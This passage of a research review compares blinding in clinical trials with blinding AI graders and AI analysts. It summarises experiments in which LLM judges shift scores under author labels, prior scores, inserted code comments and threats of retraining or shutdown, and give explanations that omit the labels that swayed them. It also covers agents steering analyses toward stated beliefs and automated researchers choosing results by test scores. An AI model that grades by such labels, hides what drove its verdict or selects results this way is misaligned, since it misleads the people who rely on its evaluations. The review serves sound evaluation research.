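When Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted for allocation concealment, missing data, trial size and patient blinding, one at a time, the estimate for assessors stayed between 1.02 and 1.04. They could not adjust for all of these factors at once, or for unrecorded differences.

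A paired comparison avoids this problem because both assessors rate patients in the same trial. This is its main advantage, and why it deserves more weight on the narrow question of whether knowing the treatment can change a rating.

Errors about who was blinded could also hide an effect. Lang and Stroup point out in *Who knew?* (2020) that authors who call a trial "double-blind" often do not state which groups were blinded. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* reviewed trials in general medical journals and found what its title states. When a report called a placebo-controlled drug trial double-blind, Moustgaard and colleagues assumed that the patients, carers and assessors were all blinded unless the text stated otherwise. When a report mentioned neither blinding nor a placebo, they assumed that nobody was blinded. If half of the supposedly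 unblinded trials had used blinded assessors, the comparison would detect only about half of any real bias. The team had planned to repeat the analysis using only trials whose status was certain, but there were too few. Assessors in a blinded trial may also work out who got which treatment, which would shrink the difference further.

Both designs select unusual trials. A research team may add a second set of assessors because it already suspects that the first will be biased, so the paired trials may overstate the usual bias. MetaBLIND may understate it, because it could use only meta-analyses that mixed blinded and unblinded trials. This excludes fields where researchers consider bias so serious that everyone blinds. Reviewers may also be more willing to pool the two kinds of trial when their results look alike.

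The type of outcome seems to explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. Most of the outcomes in the paired trials required a lot of judgement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) pooled four older between-trial studies and got a ratio of 1.01 for assessor blinding, but those studies had mixed objective outcomes with subjective ones. An assessor's hopes can hardly change a count of deaths, so including such outcomes dilutes the average. MetaBLIND's estimate for assessors, however, used only outcomes classed as subjective. Within these, the ratio was 0.94 for outcomes that needed little judgement, such as heart rate, and 1.10 for those that needed the most, such as a depression score. If subjectivity explained the disagreement, the second figure should have been lower. All of these intervals are wide, and the paired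 trials are also inconclusive. In the 2012 review, the bias was larger for clearly subjective outcomes (0.55) than for moderately subjective ones (0.93), but the trend was not statistically significant.

#### Later reviews

Two reviews have since pooled the studies of both designs. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) found 47 of them. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ratio for unblinded assessors was 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) in the paired comparisons and 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) in the between-trial ones, so between-trial studies do not always give a ratio of 1. The only between-trial estimate that adjusted for differences between trials was 1.04, based on 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials, the same numbers as in MetaBLIND. This would fit with confounding having exaggerated the effect in the other between-trial estimates, but one study is limited evidence. Pitre and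 colleagues rated nearly all the studies at high or probably high risk of bias. They had moderate confidence in the paired result and low confidence in the between-trial one.

Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) are more certain in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*. Their survey of 41 studies gives a ratio of 0.69 (0.51 to 0.93) for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes, and they rate that evidence as high certainty. The two reviews' ratings differ even though Dena Zeraatkar worked on both, which shows how much such ratings depend on judgement. Both reviews pool other researchers' studies and add no new trials.

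The evidence best supports a moderate average bias when outcomes need judgement, but the bias varies widely between trials. The paired comparisons are good evidence that the bias exists but give only a rough idea of how common it is.

### Whether blinding is worth its cost

Anand, Norrie and colleagues (2020), in *Fool's gold?*, argued in the same issue of the *BMJ* as MetaBLIND that blinded trials are not always best. Smith's summary on the website JournalFeed lists several of their reasons. Identical-looking placebos are expensive. Patients compare notes in online forums to find out which group they are in, and familiar side effects can reveal who is taking the drug. Blinding may also endanger patients, because doctors will find it hard to adjust a dose without knowing what the patient is taking, and some trials withhold additional treatments to maintain blinding. ScienceAlert's *These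 researchers claim blinding in experiments isn't always the golden choice* quotes their worry that trialists spend time and money on blinding "without a sound rationale for it".

Most of these costs come from blinding patients and doctors. Anand and colleagues themselves suggest that a trial could blind only the people who assess the outcome. Hróbjartsson and colleagues recommend something similar. They consider blinding assessors a small job compared with running a trial, and possible in nearly all trials with some ingenuity. In one study they cite, researchers digitally altered X-rays of hip fractures to hide the type of implant. Surgeons found the altered X-rays no harder to rate, and their ratings were just as reliable.

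Blinding assessors may still be unnecessary for some outcomes. Hróbjartsson and colleagues mention a study of ten large cardiovascular trials in which blinded review of the outcomes made little difference. When an outcome comes from a laboratory machine or a death certificate, an assessor's hopes can have little effect on it.

One reason to blind assessors of subjective outcomes is that, as Monaghan and colleagues note, no statistical technique can reliably remove this kind of bias once it is in the data. Hróbjartsson and colleagues also advise against checking unblinded assessors by having a blinded colleague rate a small sample of patients, because such checks have too little statistical power. In the invented trial, the unblinded assessor recorded 19 failures as successes and 9 successes as failures among 100 treated patients. A random sample of 20 of those patients would contain, on average,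 about four changes in the first direction and two in the second, a difference that could easily be chance.

### What carries over to AI graders

A grader that scores transcripts for deception from 1 to 7 does much the same job as a doctor who rates wrinkles from photographs. Neither scale has sharp boundaries between categories, so a borderline case can go either way. A program that checks whether code passes a fixed set of tests is more like a laboratory machine. If AI graders resemble human assessors, labels should do the most harm in tasks like scoring deception, and blinding should be a priority for those tasks.

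The finding about agreement also applies to AI graders, whatever causes their bias, because it follows from arithmetic. Even if an AI grader agrees with human experts on 78% or even 95% of transcripts, its bias could still be large enough to change the result of a comparison between two models. The developer also needs to count the disagreements in each direction, separately for each model, and the human experts must be blind too.

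Many AI evaluations also have a preferred result. The company hopes its safety training worked, just as a trial team hopes its new treatment works. An AI grader has no personal stake in the result, as a doctor might, but its prompt may reveal what the user wants to find, and it may have learned from its training data that safety training usually helps. The retinitis trials suggest that expectations can also bias verdicts towards the control arm, so a grader that associates new, untested methods with failure might mark one too harshly. The size of these effects in AI systems can't be inferred from the figure of 0.64 and has to be measured in experiments on the systems themselves.

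Those experiments can avoid the main weakness of the paired trials. In the wrinkle study, the blinded and unblinded ratings came from different people looking at different things. With an AI grader, as in Popov's experiment, only the label needs to change. It is also usually practical to regrade every transcript, so there is less need to rely on a small blinded sample.

Much of the medical case for blinding concerns effects on patients during the trial, which cannot happen to a transcript that was complete before the grader opened it. Patients who know that they are getting the real treatment may feel better, or report that they do. Wang and colleagues put the ratio of odds ratios at 0.36 for unblinded patients reporting their own outcomes, a much larger bias than for assessors. Monaghan and colleagues add that patients in the control group are more likely to drop out when they know their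 group. A doctor who knows the treatment may also give one group better care.

An AI system that conducts a test itself can bias the result if it knows which model it is testing. For example, an automated researcher might pick easy prompts for the safety-trained model. An auditor has some of the influence of a doctor who treats a patient, and may ask one model gentler questions or give up on it sooner.

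## Experiments that change the label an AI grader sees

Several teams have given AI graders the same text more than once and changed only the label. They have varied authors' names, earlier verdicts and statements about the verdict's consequences.

### Who wrote it

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) used real model names as labels in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*. They had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for ten titles. Each model then chose the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The models judged the posts with no names, with the true names, and with the names swapped in two ways.

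Posts generally did better under the name "Claude" and worse under the name "Gemini", whoever had written them. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% under its own name and 18.5% under Gemini's name. When ChatGPT's posts appeared under Claude's name, Gemini gave them 60.7% of its votes. Ratings changed less than choices, by at most 12 points out of 100.

This is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Thirty posts is a small sample, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. It also gives two different figures, 45.3% and 12.0%, for how often Gemini chose its own posts without labels. Even if the numbers are right, the design doesn't show whether Claude prefers posts labelled "Claude" because it takes them for its own work or because its training data describes Claude as a good writer. Gemini also voted for posts labelled "Claude", which suggests that reputation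 plays some part.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* removes the influence of reputation by leaving out the models' names. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections from a pool of 200 one-sentence story constraints, and the same ten then graded the selections. Because every model chose from the same ready-made sentences, a selection has no writing style that could reveal its source.

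The researchers first collected scores without labels. They then paired one of a grader's own selections with another model's selection that the grader had scored almost identically, making 40 pairs per grader. Each selection went back to the grader under two descriptions, as "your own selection" and as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false. The average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

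| | Labelled as the grader's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Really the grader's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Really another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Changing the label moved the score by about 0.4 points, while changing the true author made almost no difference. All ten graders gave higher scores to work labeled as their own. Six of them scored work higher when it was labeled as their own than when it had no label, and lower when it was labeled as a rival's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores for work labeled as its own, by 0.28 points, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as a rival's, by 0.34 points.

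Some graders had also appeared to favour their own selections when there were no labels. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points above other models' selections, but nearly all the other graders rated Kimi's selections highly too. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that allows for each grader's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, which left an average self-preference of 0.18 points. This fell to 0.003 when they dropped Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, two graders that put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores.

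The paper's conclusion that self-preference disappears under blind grading is a little too strong. When the researchers kept all ten graders and let the preference vary by grader, the estimate was again 0.18, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.44. That interval is compatible with no self-preference on average, but also with one as large as the label effect.

A selection of story ideas has no correct score, so we can't tell from the experiment which label made the grades less accurate. The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The direction of the bias can therefore depend on the criterion being scored.

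#### File names and newer graders

Popov tested three newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, on four documents Popov had written and never put online. Compared with a neutral file name, the name of a rival company's model raised Sonnet's marks by an average of 0.28 points out of ten. It lowered Argon's by 0.18 and Sol's by 0.02. The three graders showed no consistent preference for their own company's name.

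Some individual documents showed larger effects than these averages. Sonnet marked an answer to an economics exam question 0.75 points higher under Claude's name than under a rival's, but marked a book extract 0.56 points lower. Its average marks for the best and worst of the four documents were only 1.9 points apart. Because the bias changes direction between documents, it is hard to correct afterwards. An evaluator who measured it on the exam answer and subtracted it from the book extract's mark would make that mark less accurate.

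In a second experiment, Popov had models from the three companies write 90 texts. This time, all three graders scored texts under AI names 0.11 to 0.13 points lower than the same texts under human names. Popov also checked for self-preference under the neutral file name, adjusting for each grader's strictness and each writer's quality. Sol and Argon gave texts from their own company's model 0.34 and 0.55 points more than expected, while Sonnet gave its own 0.28 points less.

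So two of these graders favoured their own company's writing even when it had no label. The story experiment may have found no clear sign of this preference because it had removed all the writing. If the preference comes from style, renaming the files will not remove it.

How a label reaches the grader may matter too. When Popov put the file name in the prompt, Claude's name raised Sonnet's mark for the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. When Sonnet opened an uploaded file, the same name lowered the mark from 4.77 to 4.49. This exploratory check covered one document and one model, but it is a reason to test for label effects in the software that will do the real grading.

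### What an earlier grader decided

Some AI systems revise an answer until a grader accepts it. The second grading prompt may contain the score from the first round. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested how such a score affects the grader by putting invented scores in the prompt (*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, 2026).

The team wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and had GPT-5.2 produce one competent but unexceptional answer to each. Eight models graded the answers from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as acceptance. Each answer stayed the same across three versions of the grading prompt. The first version gave only the task, the answer and the rubric. The second added that the answer was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and a "prior score", which the team drew at random from 0 to just under 4.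 The team made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a usable score.

The table compares the third version of the prompt with the first:

| Grader | Change in average score (95% interval) | Change in acceptance rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −4.4 |
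| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to +0.04) | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight graders gave lower scores, though the change was tiny for two of them. The two increases in acceptance are within the margin of error. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest Llama's grading changed more than that of the two larger ones.

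The graders did not know the scores were random, and a real rejection would be some evidence that an answer is poor. But if a grader partly copies an earlier grade, the new grade is not an independent check, and anyone who relies on both counts the earlier one twice, as the jury did with the confession.

It is less clear which part of the added text caused the drop, because the third prompt contained an attempt number as well as a score. In one creative-writing task, GPT-4.1 put a 93% probability on a score of 5 without the added text, but almost all the probability on 4 with it, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The presence of an earlier failing score seemed to matter more than its size in this task. But in a summarising task, GPT-4.1 did give higher scores when the earlier score was higher. The experiment used only failing earlier scores, so it cannot show whether a high earlier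 score would inflate the next one.

#### Wrong labels with known answers

Kapetanovic and colleagues then turned to a task with correct answers. A company had used a small model to sort marketing messages into compliant, drifting and prohibited. People had checked 441 of its decisions and found about half of them wrong. The team asked GPT-4.1 to classify the messages again.

Of the 222 messages that the small model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 categorized 48 correctly when it saw no earlier decision, but only 25 when it saw the small model's wrong decision. The paper describes this 48% drop as blocked corrections. There was no drop when GPT-4.1 was told only that this was a second attempt, as it then got 51 right.

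For the other 219 messages, the small model had been right, so the team made up a wrong earlier decision for each. GPT-4.1 classified 167 of the messages correctly when it wasn't shown that decision. When it was, it switched 17 of those (10.18%) to the wrong category it had been shown, and its accuracy across all 219 fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. These results come from one model and one company's messages, but they show that an earlier verdict can make a grader less accurate as well as less generous.

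#### Decisions on similar cases

The newest grader in that study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a related kind of label on seven models from 2026. The models approve or deny requests such as refunds, which resembles grading because the model applies written criteria to a short text. The prompt also includes three similar past cases and the decision in each. The closest equivalent in a grading prompt is a set of example answers with their marks.

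One guest requested a refund because their rented flat ran out of hot water after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the refund in three of six tries when it saw no past cases. It never approved the refund when it also saw three weaker requests marked "deny", but approved it every time when those same requests were marked "approve".

Yao and colleagues repeated this with 65 requests under nine companies' and agencies' policies. They also showed the past cases without any decision, to see what the facts alone would do:

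| Model | Change in approvals when the past decisions switch from "deny" to "approve" | Change in approvals when unmarked past cases are strong requests instead of weak ones |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | −22.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | −19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | −27.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | −12.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −27.2 |
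| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −19.0 |

All figures are in percentage points. The first four models followed the recorded decisions. The last three showed no clear effect in this test, since their intervals include zero. In a second set of past cases, which differed from the request only on the disputed rule, Sol moved 7.9 points away from the recorded decisions.

The larger Claude and GPT models may therefore be better at ignoring this kind of label, and Sol was also the steadiest of Popov's three graders. But Yao and colleagues chose requests that DeepSeek found hard to decide, and other models may have found them easier. A label has less influence when the evidence seems clear. Without past cases, Sol agreed with the consensus of three human annotators 94.9% of the time on the requests the annotators had judged. An average near zero can also hide shifts in opposite directions. In the second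 set of cases, the "approve" marks raised Opus's approvals for 11 requests and lowered them for 20.

The last column of the table shows a limit of blinding. When the past cases had no decisions attached, all seven models became harsher if those cases were strong requests. A flat with only ten minutes of hot water seems to have a minor problem next to one with no water at all. Removing the marks from the examples in a grading prompt removes a label, but the examples can still change the verdict.

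### What the verdict will lead to

A grader may also learn what its score will be used for. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge each of 1,520 answers safe or unsafe. The graders were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, all now old. The answers ranged from plainly safe to plainly harmful. The borderline ones included an accurate account of which household chemicals react dangerously, with no safety warnings.

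Each grader judged every answer under four sets of instructions. One was neutral. The others added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

The largest change in the main safety results came from DeepSeek-R1 on borderline answers to prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It judged 33.1% of these answers unsafe under neutral instructions and 23.3% when the instructions said high scores would lead to wide release. One passage in the paper attributes this fall to the threat of shutdown, but the detailed results give 30.8% for that threat and 26.0% for retraining. The fall contradicted the researchers' prediction that a grader that took the consequences into account would be stricter before a wide release.

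#### How strong the evidence for leniency is

Gupta and colleagues argue that the graders became systematically more lenient. Their main evidence is that 58 of 72 comparisons showed fewer unsafe verdicts or no change. Counting "no change" as leniency makes the pattern look stronger than it is. The total also doesn't match the paper's detailed figures, which include 46 decreases, 10 results with no change and 16 increases. The decreases and unchanged results add up to 56, not 58.

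Even so, 46 decreases against 16 increases would be very unlikely if each comparison were an independent coin toss. But the comparisons are not independent, because the three conditions for each group of answers share one neutral run. If that run was unusually strict by chance, all three conditions will appear lenient. The count also leaves out a third benchmark, MT-Bench, where the graders judged refusals unsafe more often under nearly all the added instructions.

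The worst case did not recur on the other safety benchmark either. With the same grader and the same promise of release, the share of borderline WildGuard answers judged unsafe rose from 34.9% to 37.2%. The paper also reports that, averaged over all answer types in both safety benchmarks, unsafe verdicts fell by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the grader and the instructions. Averaging its detailed results gives smaller falls of 0.3 to 2.6 points. Part of the decrease came from fewer false alarms. For example, Qwen wrongly judged 10.0% of good HarmBench answers unsafe under neutral instructions and 7.3% under each of the other sets of instructions.

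The experiment lacks a control that adds equally long but irrelevant text to the instructions. Threats and promises pushed the verdicts the same way on average, so any extra remark about the importance of the evaluation might have had the same effect. The results support a small average shift in these graders' verdicts, but not the explanation that the graders were trying to protect the model from the consequences.

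#### The search for signs in the reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these reasoning traces for signs that the grader had considered the consequences, and report finding none. They conclude that reading a grader's reasoning cannot reveal this bias.

Their search used a list of terms, including "retrain", "decommission", "millions of users" and "my score". It would miss a trace that expressed the same idea in different wording, such as "this model might be taken offline". The list also contains common words such as "production", "permanently" and "consequence". A grader discussing thousands of answers about dangerous activities would probably use some of these at least occasionally, whatever its instructions. The search found no matches at all, which suggests that it may not have worked as intended.

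The number of traces is also doubtful. For some groups of 80 MT-Bench answers, the detailed results list only 9 to 13 verdicts from DeepSeek-R1, although the paper reports extracting a verdict from every judgement. The finding of zero mentions is therefore weak evidence. It would be better for people or another model to read a sample of the traces, including some where the instructions had changed the verdict.

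### Labels that graders use but do not mention

Other experiments have checked whether graders mention the labels in the short explanations they give with their verdicts. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better of two answers to everyday factual questions, or the better of two short stories. A line after each text gave its supposed source or date. GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 72% of the time when it was labelled as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, and 42% of the time when the dates were swapped. Neither grader ever mentioned a label in its explanations.

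*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six graders and added labels for the age, gender, ethnicity and education of a text's author. The graders, again mostly 2024 models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories. For each kind of label, the researchers measured how much more often a grader picked the first text when it had the favoured label, and how often the grader's explanation mentioned the label.

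In tests with stories, swapping "educated" and "uneducated" changed Qwen3-235B's choices by 74 percentage points, but only 13% of its explanations mentioned education. The same swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 65 points, and 1.5% of its explanations mentioned education. Claude 3 Haiku also favoured stories from 2025 over stories from 1950 by 71 points, but its explanations never mentioned the date. GPT-4o's choices shifted less, by 8 points for education and 16 for dates.

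Some labels had little effect on the graders' choices. Gender changed the choices by no more than 6 points in either direction and never appeared in the graders' explanations. Ethnicity also had small, inconsistent effects, but it appeared often in some graders' explanations. Qwen3-235B's explanations for factual answers included the author's ethnicity 46% of the time, although the label changed the model's choices by only 3 points.

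A grader's explanation may therefore omit a label that affected its verdict or mention one that didn't, so reading explanations is a poor way to find out whether the grader needs blinding. Swapping the label and comparing the verdicts tests this directly and takes little effort.

These explanations differ from the reasoning that Gupta and colleagues searched. The prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the graders were justifying a decision they had already written down. A grader that reasons before it chooses might mention the label more often. Still, the short explanations show what a developer would learn from the brief reasons that many grading programs store.

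### Whether code is an exception

Kapetanovic and colleagues found almost no effect in code review, where the earlier score lowered the average grade by 0.05 points. The drop was 0.28 for creative writing, 0.32 for summaries and 0.34 for factual answers. One possible reason is that code leaves less room for opinion, but five code-review tasks are too few to show that labels don't affect code grades.

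Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, found large effects when they put the label inside the code. They took 2,000 programs from a beginners' programming contest, half of them correct, and removed all the comments. They then inserted new comments, which do not affect how a program runs, and asked eight models whether each program did its task. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

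GPT-4o accepted more programs, both correct and faulty, when the comment "correct code" appeared at the top. Its acceptance rate rose from 84.7% to 92.2% for correct Python programs and from 36.9% to 49.0% for faulty ones. Suppose two AI coding assistants each write correct programs half of the time, and only one of them adds this comment. GPT-4o would accept 70.6% of that assistant's programs and 60.8% of the other's, a false advantage of about 10 percentage points.

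A comment that the author was a beginner had the opposite effect, and GPT-4o accepted 79.6% of the correct Python programs and 29.0% of the faulty ones. A comment that the author was an expert made little difference to GPT-4o. Comments that misdescribed the program's purpose did the most damage. In Java, they cut GPT-4o's accuracy on correct programs from 86.5% to 59.8%.

The difference between the two studies may come from the task or from the label. Moon and colleagues asked for a verdict on correctness and wrote the label into the program, while Kapetanovic and colleagues asked for a quality score and put the label in a separate field. Comments that make claims about the code or its author are easy to overlook when blinding a grader because they are part of the code being graded. A developer can remove them before grading for correctness, or run the program on test cases, since comments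 cannot affect the results.

### Warnings and reasoning as substitutes for blinding

Telling a grader to ignore a label may not fully remove the label's effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on one summarising task, where showing an earlier score had lowered the average grade by 0.43 points. An instruction to disregard earlier scores stopped GPT-4.1 from giving higher grades when the earlier score was higher, but the average grade still dropped by 0.46 points. Asking for a step-by-step analysis before the grade made the drop 0.63 points.

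The warning worked better on the marketing messages. For messages the small model had classified correctly, GPT-4.1 with the warning was 74.4% accurate whether or not it saw a wrong earlier decision. The interval for the difference was −5.0 to +4.6 percentage points, so a modest loss is still possible. GPT-4.1 switched 7 of 163 correct verdicts to the wrong category shown, compared with 17 of 167 without the warning. For messages the small model had got wrong, seeing the wrong decision still reduced the share GPT-4.1 corrected from 29.7% to 22.5%. Step-by-step analysis did not clearly help with either group.

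Yao and colleagues partly reduced the influence of past decisions on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Without a warning, the recorded decisions on past cases changed its approvals by 39.0 percentage points. Telling the model that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria decide the outcome reduced the change to 21.8 points. A blunter instruction not to rely on past decisions reduced it to 29.1 points. In a separate test with fictional companies, letting the model reason before it answered reduced the effect from 55.1 points to 37.5. Moon and colleagues likewise found that graders remained biased when they had to write test cases before judging the code.

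A warning can also change the grades of items that have no label. In the summarising task, adding the warning raised GPT-4.1's average grade from 4.25 to 4.50 even when the prompt contained no earlier score. A developer who adds a warning to only some grading prompts may therefore create a new difference in the grades.

Popov suggests averaging the marks of several graders, which should reduce biases that differ between models but will not remove a bias they share. All three of Popov's graders gave texts lower marks under AI names than under human names, so their average mark would also be lower.

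When a program assembles the grading prompt, leaving out a name or an earlier score takes almost no effort and works for every model. A system that revises answers can store the first score outside the prompt and compare it with the second after the grader replies.

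## Experiments on AI analysts that know the expected answer

An AI system that analyses data makes dozens of choices before it reaches a result, and an expected answer can influence each of them. For example, an agent that studies whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state must choose how to measure immigration, which countries to include, what to adjust for and which statistical model to fit. Most of these choices have several defensible options. If the agent picks the option that favours the expected answer a few times, it can reach that answer without making any error that a reviewer would catch.

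### Agents with opposing beliefs about the same data

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents the same data and question but different beliefs. The four questions were whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index. For each question, 20 agents received a paragraph stating one belief and 20 received the opposing one, for a total of 160 agents. Every agent was Claude Sonnet 4.6 working in the coding tool Claude Code. No agent was asked for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, could see the results of earlier rounds, and then chose one of its 100 models to report.

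The two groups reached different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, the estimates measure how much welfare support changes when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. Estimates from agents with pro-immigration and anti-immigration beliefs differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Among 42 human research teams that had analysed the same survey, the gap was 2.8 points. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship with welfare support. The agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points in the direction of their beliefs.

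According to the logs, the two groups got nearly identical average results on every question in the first round. The gap then widened from round to round as the agents explored different analyses, and widened again when each agent picked the model to report. In one case, two agents found nearly the same small negative effect of immigration. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while the pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to compare each country with itself over time.

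The choice of immigration measure mattered most. Models that used the existing share of immigrants mostly gave negative effects, while models that used recent migration tended to give positive ones. The odds of using recent migration were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration ones. Both measures are reasonable, so a reader of the final report would have no reason to object to either one.

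A different AI model reviewed the 160 reported analyses and passed 137 as free of major errors. The gaps above come from those 137. Human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields passed 31 of a sample of 40 by majority vote, without knowing the agent's belief or that an AI had done the work. The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen model but not the 99 models the agent had left out.

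The experiment probably overstates what a passing remark about the expected answer would do. The prompt told each agent to approach the analysis from its perspective, and every round began with a reminder of that perspective. The instructions also required 100 varied models, which gave the agent many to choose from.

#### How much a belief does on its own

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did a larger experiment in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* and found that belief had a much weaker effect. They ran 4,946 analyses with two Claude and two Qwen models on three datasets. The agents tested whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their political identity more closely.

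The prompts ranged from scepticism about the hypothesis to a demand for evidence in its favour. Between those extremes, the share of analyses that supported the hypothesis rose by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programmers. But the most demanding prompt told the agent to search exhaustively for favourable analyses and said the user did not care how it succeeded, so those increases reflect obedience more than bias. The prompts that merely called the hypothesis probably false or probably true produced only modestly different results.

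An AI auditor read the full transcripts and rejected more than half of the analyses from the two prompts that demanded support, compared with 21 to 23% of the others. Removing the rejected analyses reduced the difference in conclusions but did not eliminate it.

The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their results. Miao and colleagues repeated the belief every round and required many rounds, while Bertran and colleagues stated it once and let the agent decide how much to explore. One experiment measured the size of the estimates, and the other measured a yes-or-no conclusion. Nobody has varied these features one at a time. Since the gap in the first experiment was close to zero before the agents had seen any results, a belief most likely affects the analysis mainly through feedback, because agents look for a reason to change the analysis only when they see an estimate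 that conflicts with the belief.

### Choosing a result after seeing the test scores

An automated researcher that develops machine-learning methods gets this kind of feedback from test scores. Suppose it tries five equally good methods that would each get 70% of questions right in the long run. On a test of 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the five will score 71.7% on average, and the best of 100 would score 73.6%. Reporting only the best score therefore overstates how good that method is. The usual safeguard is to choose the method by its score on separate validation data and use the test data once, at the end.

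Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, checked whether two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, followed this rule. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so that the systems could not have met it in training. From each of 20 projects per system they took five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on training, validation and test scores alike. Then they reversed the test scores, giving the worst candidate the best one, and left everything else unchanged. The part of each system that selects results judged both versions ten times:

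| Candidate selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems used the test scores to choose. This can be reasonable, because a method that does well in validation and badly on the test may have a fault. But the system then reports the same test score as if it had played no part in the choice. These systems relied on models that are now old, but a stronger model would not necessarily solve this problem, because the score was part of the information used to make the choice. Withholding the test score until the system has chosen would solve it.

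Luo and colleagues also ran what amounts to a blinding experiment on benchmark choice. They offered The AI Scientist v2 twenty versions of the puzzle under meaningless code names and asked it to pick four. When the list included the best known score for each version, 47% of its choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels. Without those scores, 18% did, close to the 20% that an even spread across levels would give. Hiding the scores made no difference to Agent Laboratory, which mostly took the first four on the list either way.

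A finished paper rarely reveals this kind of selection. An LLM auditor that saw only the paper was right 53.5% of the time about whether the results had been selected after the fact, barely better than guessing. With the logs and code, it was right 70% of the time.

### Names that bring the answer with them

An analyst can also expect an answer because it recognises the subject. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents reported published findings from memory instead of analysing the data. The referee dataset is well known, so an agent may recall the result from the dataset's name alone.

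Cuccarese's protocol deals with this by replacing names with codes. The analyst first finds the columns containing names the model may have read about, codes those names, and disguises any other features that could reveal them. The analyst then shuffles the rows, has the same model rank the coded and named versions separately, and translates the codes back to compare the two rankings.

Cuccarese tried this on four cancers. For each one, Claude received seven numerical features of 100 genes, such as how often tumours carry a mutation in the gene, and ranked the 20 best drug targets. Its instructions were to use only those features.

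| Cancer | Genes on both top-20 lists | Approved drug targets found on each list |
|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia | 18 | 6 of 6 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 16 | 1 of 1 |
| Colorectal cancer | 18 | 1 of 1 |
| Glioblastoma, a brain cancer | 15 | 3 of 3 |

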